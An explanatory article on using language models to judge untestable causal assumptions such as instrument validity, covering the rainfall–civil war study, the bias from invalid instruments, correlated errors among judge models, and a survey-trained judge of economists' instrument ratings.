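# Language models as judges of untestable scientific assumptions

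## Assumptions that data cannot test, and language models as their judges

Many conclusions about cause and effect in economics, medicine and political science depend on untestable assumptions, which the available data could not refute even if there were unlimited amounts of it. Traditionally, experts such as referees, seminar audiences and rival researchers have argued about whether to believe these assumptions. In the past few years, researchers have also begun asking language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to judge them. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to assess a claim, an argument or a piece of work, and its output is called a verdict. It is hard to find out how good the verdicts are because nobody has an answer key for untestable assumptions.

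### Rainfall and civil war

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, asked whether poor economic growth causes civil war in sub-Saharan Africa. Comparing growth with conflict directly would not answer the question, because people who expect a war stop investing, which can slow growth before the fighting starts, and bad government can cause both slow growth and war. They needed something that affected growth for reasons unrelated to politics, and used rainfall. Only 1 percent of cropland in the median African country was irrigated, so a dry year meant a bad harvest and lower national income.

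Rain is the instrument here, a variable that shifts the treatment (economic growth) and that researchers use to estimate the treatment's effect on an outcome (conflict). With data on 41 countries from 1981 to 1999, Miguel and colleagues estimated that a five-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflict was under way in 27 percent of all country-years, so the effect was very large. Ordinary regressions on the same data, without the instrument, had shown no statistically significant effect of growth, so the finding depends on whether rain is a valid instrument.

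The argument from rainfall holds only if rain affects conflict solely through the economy. Miguel and colleagues considered the alternatives they could think of. Floods might wash out roads and keep government troops from reaching rebels, but then wet years should bring more conflict, and they bring less. Mud might keep both armies from fighting, which is a more serious problem because it would produce the pattern in the data. They checked rainfall against the extent of usable roads and found no significant relationship. Drought might come with heat that raises tempers, but the conflicts followed the dry weather by a year. They conceded that they could not definitively rule out a direct effect, though they thought it minor.

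*Rainfall and conflict* (Sarsons, 2015) tested whether rain influences religious riots in India only through income. Some Indian districts lie downstream from irrigation dams, so income there depends much less on rain. If rain influenced riots only through income, it should have had much less influence on riots in those districts. But it predicted riots there just as strongly as elsewhere. In the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*, the economist Jed Friedman raised some doubts about an early version of this test. For example, riots could spread from rain-fed districts into dam-fed ones. Sarsons also looked at rain in the same year, whereas the African study also used the previous year's rain, which might still be a valid instrument.

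Jonathan Mellon of West Point criticized weather instruments more broadly. Researchers have used weather as an instrument for many treatments besides income, and each study relies on weather changing its treatment. Any of these treatments is then a possible second route from weather to the outcome in another study. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV?* reports that an early version of Mellon's paper counted at least 195 such variables, and the assumptions behind all those studies can hardly all be true. The title of the published 2025 article includes "194 Potential Exclusion-Restriction Violations". Mellon also calculated how large the direct effects of weather would have to be to matter, and the summary *Weather Instruments Under Threat* reports that plausible sizes were often enough to overturn published results. *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as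 instruments* (2022), a blog review of the working paper, quotes a rule of thumb that Mellon takes from the economist Scott Cunningham. The rule is that a good instrument should have a "certain ridiculousness", because its link to the outcome should look absurd until someone explains the treatment in between. Weather doesn't meet this standard because it affects so much of social life.

None of this proves that rain had a direct effect on African civil wars. Sarsons studied riots in India, and Mellon's catalogue lists only possible routes. The critics made the assumption hard to believe, which is about as much as anyone can do with an untestable assumption. By contrast, Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict: A Comment*, objected to how the study measured rainfall shocks, which the two sides could debate by rerunning the regressions.

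### Why the data can check only one of the three conditions

Economists write these conditions in the notation of potential outcomes. Let Z be the instrument, D the treatment and Y the outcome. Y(d, z) is the outcome a unit would have if its treatment were d and its instrument z, whatever their actual values were. Han (2024), in *Mining Causality*, states the requirements for a valid instrument as follows, with relevance and independence needing to hold only after adjustment for measured background variables X:

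- Relevance: the distribution of D changes with the value of Z. Rain has to move growth.
- Exclusion: Y(d, z) = Y(d) for every d and z. Once growth is fixed, changing the rain changes nothing about conflict.
- Independence: Y(d) is statistically independent of Z for every d. Dry years do not fall systematically on countries that were heading for war anyway.

When the conditions hold, researchers can recover a causal effect from the data. Economists use "identification" for the argument that the conditions hold. If the effect differs from unit to unit, estimating an average effect also requires monotonicity, which means the instrument must push every unit that reacts to it in the same direction.

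Relevance involves only Z and D, which are both in the dataset. Miguel and colleagues could regress growth on rainfall and find a relationship, though a somewhat weak one. Exclusion compares Y(d, z) with Y(d, z′), the conflict in the same country and year with the same growth but different rainfall. At most one of these ever happens. Independence concerns what conflict would have been at every level of growth, but the data contain it only at the level that occurred.

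Comparing country-years that had equal growth but different rainfall could show a difference in civil war even if rain had no direct effect on it. A country that grew by 2 percent through a drought probably had something else in its favour, such as a competent government, and competent governments also have fewer civil wars. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally. When treatment and outcome have unobserved common causes, the instrument and the outcome can remain related at a fixed level of treatment even though exclusion holds.

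The African data cannot show how much of rainfall's effect on conflict runs through growth. In the regressions of Miguel and colleagues, 10 percent less rain goes with roughly half a percentage point less growth, and with about 1.2 points more risk of conflict a year later. If all of the 1.2 points run through growth, each lost point of growth raises conflict risk by about 2.5 points. If half of them run through some other route, each lost point raises it by about 1.25. Both possibilities fit the same rainfall, growth and conflict figures. A thousand more years of data would make the estimates more precise but would still not show how the 1.2 points divide between the two routes.

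Research designs without an instrument also have untestable assumptions. Difference-in-differences, a popular design, compares the changes in a treated and an untreated group. It assumes parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this assumption with American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nobody can observe how insurance coverage in those states would have changed without the expansion. Studies that only adjust for measured differences between treated and untreated people assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the measured variables account for every common cause of treatment and outcome.

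### Partial checks

Statisticians have found ways to catch some violations. All of them work in one direction only.

The overidentification test needs more instruments than treatments. Each instrument gives an estimate of the effect, and if the effect is the same for everyone, valid instruments should give the same estimate apart from chance differences. Clear disagreement means that at least one instrument is invalid or that the effect varies. Agreement is less informative, because instruments can share a flaw. For example, rainfall and temperature might both affect conflict by making travel harder or easier, and both could then give the same wrong estimate. In *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, a guide to studies that use the differing severity of human court judges as an instrument, Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025) recommend such tests as probes but hold that identification ultimately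 rests on institutional and economic grounds.

A second family of tests looks for patterns that a valid instrument could not produce. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explain them with a lottery that Oregon held in 2008 for the right to apply for Medicaid. Winning is the instrument and enrolment is the treatment. The share of people who enrolled and saw a doctor more than twice in six months must be at least as large among winners as among losers, because the difference is the fraction of people who enrol only if they win and then see a doctor more than twice, which cannot be negative. Similarly, the share who did not enrol and saw a doctor more than twice must be no larger among winners than among losers. Both inequalities must hold for every possible set of outcomes. If the data violate either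 one, then exclusion, independence or monotonicity has failed. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, derives a version of the test that can distinguish violations of exclusion from violations of monotonicity.

Słoczyński and colleagues warn that a failure to reject is no evidence of validity, "even with large data". For example, if the winning letter itself reminded some people to see a doctor, that would violate exclusion. Every inequality would still hold, though, because the large difference in enrolment between winners and losers would mask a modest effect of the letter.

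Without monotonicity the test becomes weaker still. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives the inequality that exclusion and independence imply by themselves when treatment and instrument each take two values:

P(Y in A, D = d | Z = 0) + P(Y not in A, D = d | Z = 1) ≤ 1

Under exclusion, each person has a single outcome at treatment d, which lies either in the set A or outside it. Under independence, the proportions are the same at both values of the instrument, so the two terms cannot add up to more than 100 percent. The Oregon data would violate the inequality if, for example, 60 percent of losers stayed unenrolled and had no doctor's visits, while 60 percent of winners stayed unenrolled and had at least one. Only an enormous direct effect would produce that pattern. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*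 (2018) shows that when the treatment varies continuously, as economic growth does, validity has no testable implications unless one adds restrictions on how the variables relate. Assuming continuous relationships is enough to restore some testable implications, at least in theory.

The usual check for parallel trends is to compare the trends before the expansion. If coverage in expansion and non-expansion states was already drifting apart, the assumption looks doubtful. But trends that were parallel until the expansion may still diverge afterwards for some unrelated reason. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. The earlier parallel trend does not justify concluding that bar mitzvahs, which are held at 13, make boys taller.

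Pre-trend tests also miss real drifts. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the treatment had no effect, but the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. Among the samples that passed the pre-trend test, 24.9 percent still showed a statistically significant effect, compared with a nominal error rate of 5 percent. The test did help, since the figure was 71.7 percent without screening. But the samples that pass are the ones in which random noise hides the drift, and the same noise carries over into the estimate of the effect. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) offers confidence intervals that remain valid after a passed test, but they require a further assumption, also untestable with the data, that links violations of parallel trends before the treatment to violations after it.

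### Untestable assumptions and untested hypotheses

Researchers also ask judge models about hypotheses that nobody has tested yet, for instance that a certain compound slows the growth of a certain tumour. In both tasks a model gives an opinion on a claim, but somebody can run the tumour experiment. If a model rates five hundred such hypotheses, its users can learn how often it was right once the results come in. They cannot do this for the claim that rain affected African wars through economic growth alone, because no data can test it.

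The line is less sharp in practice than in the definitions, because an untestable assumption is related to factual claims that can be tested. Whether heavy rain closes roads in Zambia is a factual question, and a judge model's answer to it can be checked (Friedman, who worked there, reports that rain cuts off whole districts for months). Exclusion, however, requires that there be no other route from instrument to outcome, including routes that nobody has thought of. One well-documented route is enough to refute it, but dismissing a list of possible routes can't establish it. A judge model can therefore support its rejection of an instrument with a reason that people can look up, but it can't support an acceptance in the same way.

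### What a judge model does, and why researchers want one

A judge model may accept or reject a claim, score it, for example from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two items. Sheth and colleagues use the first form, with one model judging exclusion and another judging independence, while Han trains a judge on validity scores from a survey of economists. Pairwise choices are convenient for ranking long lists, but the better of two instruments may still be a bad one. Some judges can also abstain when they lack evidence.

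The main appeal of using language models is the number of possibilities they can consider. Han has a language model propose candidate instruments, 40 at a time in each example, and expects such a search to be far more extensive than human researchers could manage. Sheth and colleagues work with a database of more than 300 social and economic indicators. Any three could in principle serve as treatment, outcome and instrument, which makes over 26 million combinations, too many for a panel of economists to review. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose language models as "proxy domain experts" that argue about the conditions that statistical tests cannot check.

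The case for using language models as judges goes beyond saving time. Han observes that the defence of an exclusion restriction is largely rhetorical and depends on telling a convincing story about a particular setting, and language models are good at working with stories. Mellon's paper includes a simple procedure for searching the literature for other things an instrument affects, and a model trained on much of that literature might do something similar in seconds. The same training is also a worry. A convincing story about rain and harvests persuaded many economists, and a model trained on their many papers repeating it may accept it too. Han does not propose leaving the decision to the model and writes that AI "cannot be the ultimate authority (at least not yet)".

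### Scoring a judge without an answer key

Most studies compare the judge with human experts, and the simplest comparison, the percentage of cases on which they agree, can mislead badly. Suppose an expert and a judge model each assess 100 proposed instruments:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Judge model rejects | 10 | 10 |

The judge and the expert agree on 80 of the 100 instruments. But each accepts 80 percent of them, and two raters who randomly accepted 80 percent would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge did worse on the 20 instruments that the expert rejected, accepting 10 of them. If the expert was right about those 20,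 the judge's false acceptance rate, the share of invalid claims it accepts, is 50 percent.

For scores, studies often report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the expert gives five instruments 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of ten, and the judge model gives them 9, 10, 8, 6 and 7. The judge has swapped the top two and the bottom two, which puts each of those four one place off. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and Spearman's usual formula gives 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8, a high correlation. Yet with a pass mark of 6, the expert would reject all five instruments and the judge would accept them all. Rank correlation does not measure how lenient a judge is. Correcting for leniency requires calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores to the expert's scale.

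Agreement with an expert is worth as much as the expert's opinion, and a judge that had perfectly matched the economists who found the rainfall study convincing in 2004 would have accepted its instrument. Researchers have therefore tried several substitutes for the truth:

- Expert opinion, from surveys or from ratings of individual items. It is available for almost any question, and the judge can inherit the experts' blind spots.
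- Discredited cases, in which the field accepted an assumption and later turned against it. Sheth and colleagues include rainfall among theirs. A model may recognise such a case from its training text without being able to reason about a new one.
- Planted flaws, which researchers insert into otherwise sound work. The right answer is known for certain, but only for the sorts of mistake that someone thought of planting.
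- Later results, which come closest to a real answer key and exist only for untested hypotheses.

Sheth and colleagues also check whether different proposed instruments give similar estimates of the effect. This check has the same weakness as the overidentification test, because instruments with the same flaw will give similar estimates.

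## What happens to a result when a wrong assumption is accepted

When a judge model accepts an invalid instrument, the later analysis does not reveal the mistake. The regression still produces an estimate with a standard error. The estimate's bias depends on how strongly the instrument affects the outcome directly and how strongly it affects the treatment.

### The bias from one invalid instrument

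Suppose that the treatment D and the outcome Y follow two linear equations (leaving out constants):

D = pZ + v

Y = bD + gZ + u

The researcher wants to know b, the effect of the treatment. The first-stage effect p is the change in the treatment when the instrument Z rises by one unit. The direct effect g is the instrument's effect on the outcome through routes other than the treatment, and the exclusion restriction is the assumption that g is zero. All other influences are in u and v. These may be related to each other, which is why the researcher needs an instrument. Z is unrelated to both u and v.

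With one instrument, the estimate is the covariance of Z and Y divided by the covariance of Z and D. In a large sample the two covariances approach

Cov(Z, Y) = (bp + g) × Var(Z)

Cov(Z, D) = p × Var(Z)

and the estimate therefore approaches b + g/p. The bias is g/p.

If the treatment's true effect on the outcome is 0.10, the instrument's direct effect on the outcome is 0.04 and its first-stage effect on the treatment is 0.20, the estimate tends to 0.10 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.30, three times the true effect. A one-unit rise in the instrument adds 0.02 to the outcome through the treatment and 0.04 directly, but the estimate is calculated as if all 0.06 came through the treatment. If the direct effect were −0.04, the estimate would tend to −0.10, which has the wrong sign.

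In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) generalize the formula so that the numerator is the covariance between the instrument and everything else that affects the outcome. A failure of independence therefore biases the estimate in the same way as a failure of exclusion, and the data look the same in both cases.

The sample size does not appear in g/p, so more data cannot reduce the bias. Suppose 1,000 observations give a standard error of 0.15. An estimate of 0.30 then has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.59, which includes the true value of 0.10. With 100,000 observations, the interval shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.33, and the true value is far outside it.

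A weak instrument magnifies the error because p is in the denominator. With the same direct effect of 0.04, the estimate tends to 0.20 if p is 0.40, to 0.90 if p is 0.05, and to 4.10 if p is 0.01. In the rainfall study, the relationship between rain and growth was somewhat weak, so even a small direct effect of rain on conflict could have distorted the result a lot.

Published research shows signs of this pattern. Lal and colleagues replicated 67 articles from three leading political science journals, containing 70 designs with instruments. Researchers often use an instrument because they suspect that an ordinary regression exaggerates the effect, so the instrument should tend to give a smaller estimate. It gave a larger one in 68 of the 70 designs, and one at least five times as large in 24. In the studies without random assignment, the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, as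 g/p would predict, but this relationship almost disappeared in the experiments.

Other things could contribute to the gap, such as measurement error in the treatment or effects that differ between people, and Lal and colleagues cannot say which estimates are wrong. But they think invalid instruments are the main reason for the gap. In 60 percent of the designs, the researchers had defended the instrument with theory or knowledge of the subject, which is the kind of argument a judge model would have to assess.

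### Screening a hundred candidates

The formula gives the damage from one wrong acceptance. The number of wrong acceptances depends on the judge's error rates and on how many of the candidates were valid.

In a made-up example, a language model proposes 100 instruments, of which 20 are valid, and a judge model accepts 80 percent of the valid ones and 30 percent of the invalid ones. The judge therefore accepts 16 valid instruments and 24 invalid ones, so 40 percent of the accepted instruments are valid. That is double the original share, but a researcher who picks an accepted instrument at random will still probably get an invalid one.

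For nine in ten accepted instruments to be valid, the judge could accept only about 2 percent of the invalid ones. A wider search makes the problem worse. Suppose a computer tries every combination of variables in a database and only 1 in 100 is valid. If the judge accepts 80 percent of valid instruments and 30 percent of invalid ones, fewer than 3 percent of the instruments it accepts are valid.

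An obvious remedy is to require two critics to accept. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the valid instruments and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the invalid ones. That leaves 12.8 valid instruments out of 20 accepted, or 64 percent. If the two critics always make the same errors, they accept the same 40 instruments as one critic would, and the second adds nothing. (Two critics who each judge a different condition, as in the system of Sheth and colleagues, do not provide a second opinion on either condition.)

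### Judges that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

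Kim and colleagues also used single models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Similarly, if a model proposes an instrument and overlooks a direct route from it to the outcome, a similar model judging that instrument may well overlook the route too.

Multiple-choice questions are quite different from verdicts on plausibility. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, included a closer task, in which the judge has to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An error was any departure from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli summarised the overlap with a standard formula for the effective number of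 independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the plausibility task r was 0.33, so nine judges were worth about 2.5 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 88.7 percent of the items, while the best single judge was right on 91.2 percent. People also make shared errors, but by the same measure the human annotators on this task were worth 4.0 independent ones.

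On another of Kohli's tasks, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of these. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so the nine judges' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the items in a general test set. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of safety questions, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, compared with an average of 71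 percent for the individual judges.

Hard items alone don't seem to explain the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the errors of smaller models, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on the general test set. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel did slightly worse on the general set than GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of language models also correlate with those of commercial "decision models".

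Nobody has measured these correlations for verdicts on instruments. If the figure of 0.56 applied to both valid and invalid candidates, two critics in the screening example would both accept 14.6 valid instruments and 16.6 invalid ones. The accepted instruments would be 47 percent valid, which is much closer to the 40 percent for one critic than to the 64 percent for two independent critics.

Some systems nevertheless rely on independent errors. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, present a system called Tree-Query for causal discovery, the task of working out which variables cause which. For each pair of variables it asks a short series of questions, such as whether a hidden common cause affects both, and puts each question to a panel of "experts". Ding and colleagues assume that each expert is wrong with a probability of at most α, which is below one half, and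 that the experts' errors are approximately independent. With m experts per question and M questions, they derive

P(correct) ≥ 1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²)

which approaches certainty as the panel grows. If there are four questions and each expert is wrong 30 percent of the time, 55 experts per question are enough to guarantee 95 percent.

However, a single base model, such as Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B, plays all the experts, in roles such as "Backdoor Criterion Expert". Ding and colleagues justify treating the experts as independent by attributing each one's errors to its own internal mechanisms, but the roles share a model and its training data. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.2, the guarantee of near certainty would no longer hold, because the 55 experts would be equivalent to fewer than 5 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 1/0.2 = 5.

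Tree-Query may still be useful without its guarantee. With Qwen2.5-7B, it made about 31 errors per causal graph, compared with 52 when the same model answered a single direct question about each pair. Asking several narrow questions seems to help, even if the experts are correlated.

### Picking the best-scored candidate

Researchers with a ranked list of candidates usually choose the top one. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the top candidate on a long list usually ranks there for both reasons.

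Suppose each score is the sum of the candidate's real merit and the judge's error, and the two are unrelated and normally distributed with the same spread. The best-scored of 100 candidates will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in merit, and the judge will also have overrated it by 1.8 standard deviations. With 10,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.7. The wider search finds a better candidate, but the score exaggerates its merit by more. A second judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with those of the first would overrate the winner of 100 by about 1.0 standard deviation, so it would tend to confirm the choice because the two judges share some of their errors.

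A judge model's errors probably favour obscure instruments. The model rejects an instrument when it can name another route from it to the outcome. It can easily do this for rainfall because researchers have written about so many of rainfall's effects. An instrument that few people have studied may get a high score only because nobody has described what else it affects.

Researchers and journals then select again, based on the estimates. Lal and colleagues found that the standard error with an instrument was typically 3.8 times that of an ordinary regression, so an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. They warn that this encourages selective reporting. Results from invalid instruments are more likely to be selected because bias can make the estimates large.

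The 40 accepted instruments from the screening example show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true effect is 0.10, every standard error is also 0.10, and all 24 invalid instruments have the earlier bias of 0.20. A valid instrument has a 17 percent chance of producing a significant estimate, and an invalid one has an 85 percent chance. On average, about 3 valid and 20 invalid instruments will give significant results. Only about one in eight of the instruments behind those results is valid, compared with two in five of all the instruments the judge accepted. If the direct effects had the opposite sign, only about 4 of the 24 invalid instruments would give significant results, nearly all with the wrong sign.

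### Invalid instruments that agree

Comparing the estimates from several accepted instruments can fail to reveal that they are invalid, because two invalid instruments give the same estimate in a large sample whenever their g/p ratios match. For example, an instrument with g = 0.04 and p = 0.20 gives 0.30, and so does one with g = 0.01 and p = 0.05. The overidentification test would not detect that these two are invalid.

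This needn't be a coincidence. Suppose that rainfall and temperature affect both growth and conflict only through harvests. A one-unit better harvest raises growth by a and changes the risk of conflict by c through some route other than growth, such as cheaper food. If an instrument changes the harvest by h, its first-stage effect is p = ah and its direct effect is g = ch. The ratio g/p is c/a, which doesn't depend on h. Every weather variable that works only through harvests would therefore give the same wrong estimate, however strongly it affects them.

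Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, point out that a model can fit the data and still give the wrong answer about the effect of interest. They also interpret the J-statistic, the usual measure of disagreement in an overidentification test. A researcher with several instruments can get different estimates by weighting them differently. They prove that, in large samples with modest violations, the range of estimates available at a given standard error is proportional to the square root of J, so if J is small, reweighting cannot change the estimate by much. When the g/p ratios match, every weighting gives about 0.30, and the researcher can honestly report that the result is robust to the choice of weights.

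Judges can also agree with each other for the same reason that estimates do. If a judge model accepts ten weather variables based on one argument about harvests, any error in that argument is likely to affect all ten estimates.

### Testing an assumption on imputed outcomes

Some researchers have tried to use a model's knowledge to make an untestable assumption testable. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same measured characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with and without it. The data contain only one of these two outcomes for each person. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a language model fill in the other one. The system, called ProCI, works in a loop:

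1. The model names a common cause that the dataset lacks. For a study of job training, DeepSeek-R1 suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history.
2. The model chooses a type of distribution for the new variable and estimates its parameters for each person. The system then draws a value for that person.
3. The model imputes the outcome that each person would have had under the other treatment.
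4. A statistical test checks whether treatment is unrelated to the completed pairs of outcomes, given the measured and invented variables. If the test finds a relationship, the loop starts again with another variable.

ProCI assumes that the model's general knowledge covers all the relevant hidden causes, which would make the model an approximately unbiased source of the missing outcomes. The paper also proves that in large samples the test gives the same result on imputed outcomes as on real ones. But the proof requires a matrix of similarities between people, computed from the imputed values, to come to match the matrix from the true values, so it assumes that the imputations are already accurate in the respect that matters for the test.

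Without that condition, this part of the test can pass when unconfoundedness is false. Suppose it is false because trainees are more motivated than other job seekers with the same records. Without training, 70 percent of the trainees would have found work, while only 40 percent of the others did. If the model imputes 40 percent for the trainees, the imputed outcomes are unrelated to training and this part of the test passes. If it imputes 70 percent, the test correctly fails. Either way, the result depends on which figure the model imputes, because the dataset has no information on how the trainees would have done without training. The test is therefore an indirect way of getting the model's judgment on whether unconfoundedness holds, but the p-value makes that judgment look like a finding from the data.

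The procedure isn't completely circular. The model's text data may include reports of experiments in which people like the trainees went untrained, which would be evidence from outside the dataset. But that evidence would help only if the imputations were accurate, which researchers would have to check separately. If they found that the imputations were accurate, they could average the difference between each person's two outcomes to get the treatment effect, without testing unconfoundedness.

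The model estimates each person's value for an invented variable partly from that person's treatment and outcome. In one illustration, it infers that a patient has a high income because the patient had surgery and recovered well. A variable made this way will be related to both treatment and outcome even if every income estimate is wrong, so a strong relationship does not show that the model has found a real common cause.

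The experiments give the method mixed support. On a well-known dataset about job training, where a randomised experiment provides a benchmark, one version using GPT-4o had an error of 0.040 in the estimated effect on new data. Without the test on imputed outcomes, the error was 0.089. Adding ProCI with GPT-4o to a different estimation method, TARNet, increased the error from 0.147 to 0.322. The results of the job training experiment have been in print since 1986, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them, which would not be possible with a new study's results.

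### Whether models should decide at all

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* that a language model should have no part in deciding whether one variable causes another or in which direction, either by settling the question itself or by having its opinion count as prior knowledge in a statistical algorithm. They would let it help with the search, for example by suggesting where an algorithm should look first, as long as a statistical score or test determines the final choice.

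Wu and colleagues argue that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, whereas a causal model describes each variable in terms of its direct causes. Suppose a text describes rain that makes the ground wet, so that people walk carefully. A language model uses the word "rain" to predict the careful walking even when the text has already mentioned the wet ground. In a causal model, the rain is irrelevant to how people walk once the ground is known to be wet. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B, and report that some of the models did much worse when a text mentioned the effect before the cause.

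Wu and colleagues criticize algorithms that add a model's opinions to a statistical score. The two quantities are on different scales, so one can outweigh the other, and the sum may lose the mathematical properties that guarantee a correct result. They also suspect that many good published results come from prompts that contain the answer. In their experiments with GPT-4 on 14 small datasets, the combined score failed to remove most of the false causal claims that GPT-4 made when it worked from ordinary background texts.

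The argument from word order is the weakest of these. A series of next-word predictions can express any probability distribution over texts, including that of texts written by people who understand causation perfectly, so predicting one word at a time doesn't limit what a model can represent. The experiments are more convincing, but they used models now several generations old.

The best argument for using a judge model on untestable assumptions is that no statistical test can make the decision instead. In causal discovery, an algorithm can often compare two causal graphs by how well they fit the data. With a single instrument, data cannot settle whether exclusion holds, so someone has to judge. The alternative to a judge model is then a human expert, who can also be wrong and may know less about distant fields. Wu and colleagues object that a model which repeats a causal link from its prompt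 or training has only retrieved known facts. That objection is fair if the aim is to discover something new, but one known fact can be enough to reject an instrument.

This reply supports letting a model reject instruments much more than it supports letting a model accept them. In the screening example, a judge that could only reject would leave an economist with 40 candidates to examine instead of 100, but it would also discard 4 valid ones. Read strictly, the rule of Wu and colleagues forbids even this, since the model would be deciding that a causal route exists. But their own search method allows something similar. Before the algorithm starts, a language model removes pairs of variables that are very unlikely to be causally related.

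## Agreement with experts on causal assumptions

Human experts are the usual alternative to judge models, so researchers have measured how often the two agree. Han compared a judge model with economists who had rated instruments. Medical researchers have compared models with reviewers who rate studies for confounding, the distortion from common causes that the unconfoundedness assumption rules out.

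### Seventy instruments and nine economists

Han got the instruments from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Two of the six research questions were about how attending college and staying longer in school affect earnings. The others were about how price affects demand for fish, how labour and capital affect a factory's output, how Indian farmers influence each other's use of new technology, and how Indonesian teenagers influence each other's smoking.

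Han's prompts never mentioned instruments, because a model told to look for them tends to repeat the ones in textbooks. For the college question, GPT-4 played a high school graduate and listed forty factors that would affect the decision to attend but would affect later earnings only through attendance. It then picked out the factors unrelated to ability, personality and school quality. This left 70 candidate instruments across the six questions. Some were well known, such as the distance from home to college, and some seemed new, such as campus crime rates.

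Nine empirical economists then rated all 70 instruments from 1 to 5 for validity and for familiarity, meaning how likely the instrument was to exist in earlier research. For each question, Han used the average validity score of the instruments with the top familiarity score as a benchmark. The benchmarks ranged from 2.00 for smoking to 3.72 for factory output. Twenty-one unfamiliar instruments met or exceeded the benchmark for their question. Campus housing capacity, for instance, scored 3.33 against a benchmark of 2.63.

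The 21 instruments are less impressive than they sound. Ten of them come from the smoking question, where the threshold was 2 out of 5, and three of those ten (school policies on smoking, academic performance and a record of disciplinary trouble at school) only just reached it. An instrument's score as a novelty also comes only from the economists who found it unfamiliar. Fuel costs are on the list, scoring 4.00, although economists have long used suppliers' costs as instruments for price, so probably only a few of the nine economists failed to recognise them. Scores like 4.00, 3.50 and 3.33 are typical of averages over very few people.

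### Training a judge on the survey

Han wanted to rate thousands more candidates, but human experts would have cost far too much, so Han built a judge model from the survey in three steps.

The first step was to remove some of the noise from the experts' scores, since some economists are stricter than others and nine opinions make an unsteady average. (Two more economists who had left some validity scores blank were included at this stage.) In Han's statistical model, each instrument has a hidden quality θ and each expert has a leniency b. The probability that the expert gives the instrument a score of s or lower is

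P(score ≤ s) = Λ(κₛ − θ − b)

where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and the κ's are cutoffs between neighbouring scores. Suppose the cutoff between 3 and 4 is 1, and the instrument's quality is 0. An expert of average leniency (b = 0) then gives it a 4 or 5 with a probability of 27 percent, and a lenient one with b = 1 does so with a probability of 50 percent. The denoised score is the score that an expert of average leniency would be expected to give. The model also pulls each instrument towards the average of its domain, as Han calls each of the six research questions, and it pulls hardest when the instrument has few or inconsistent scores.

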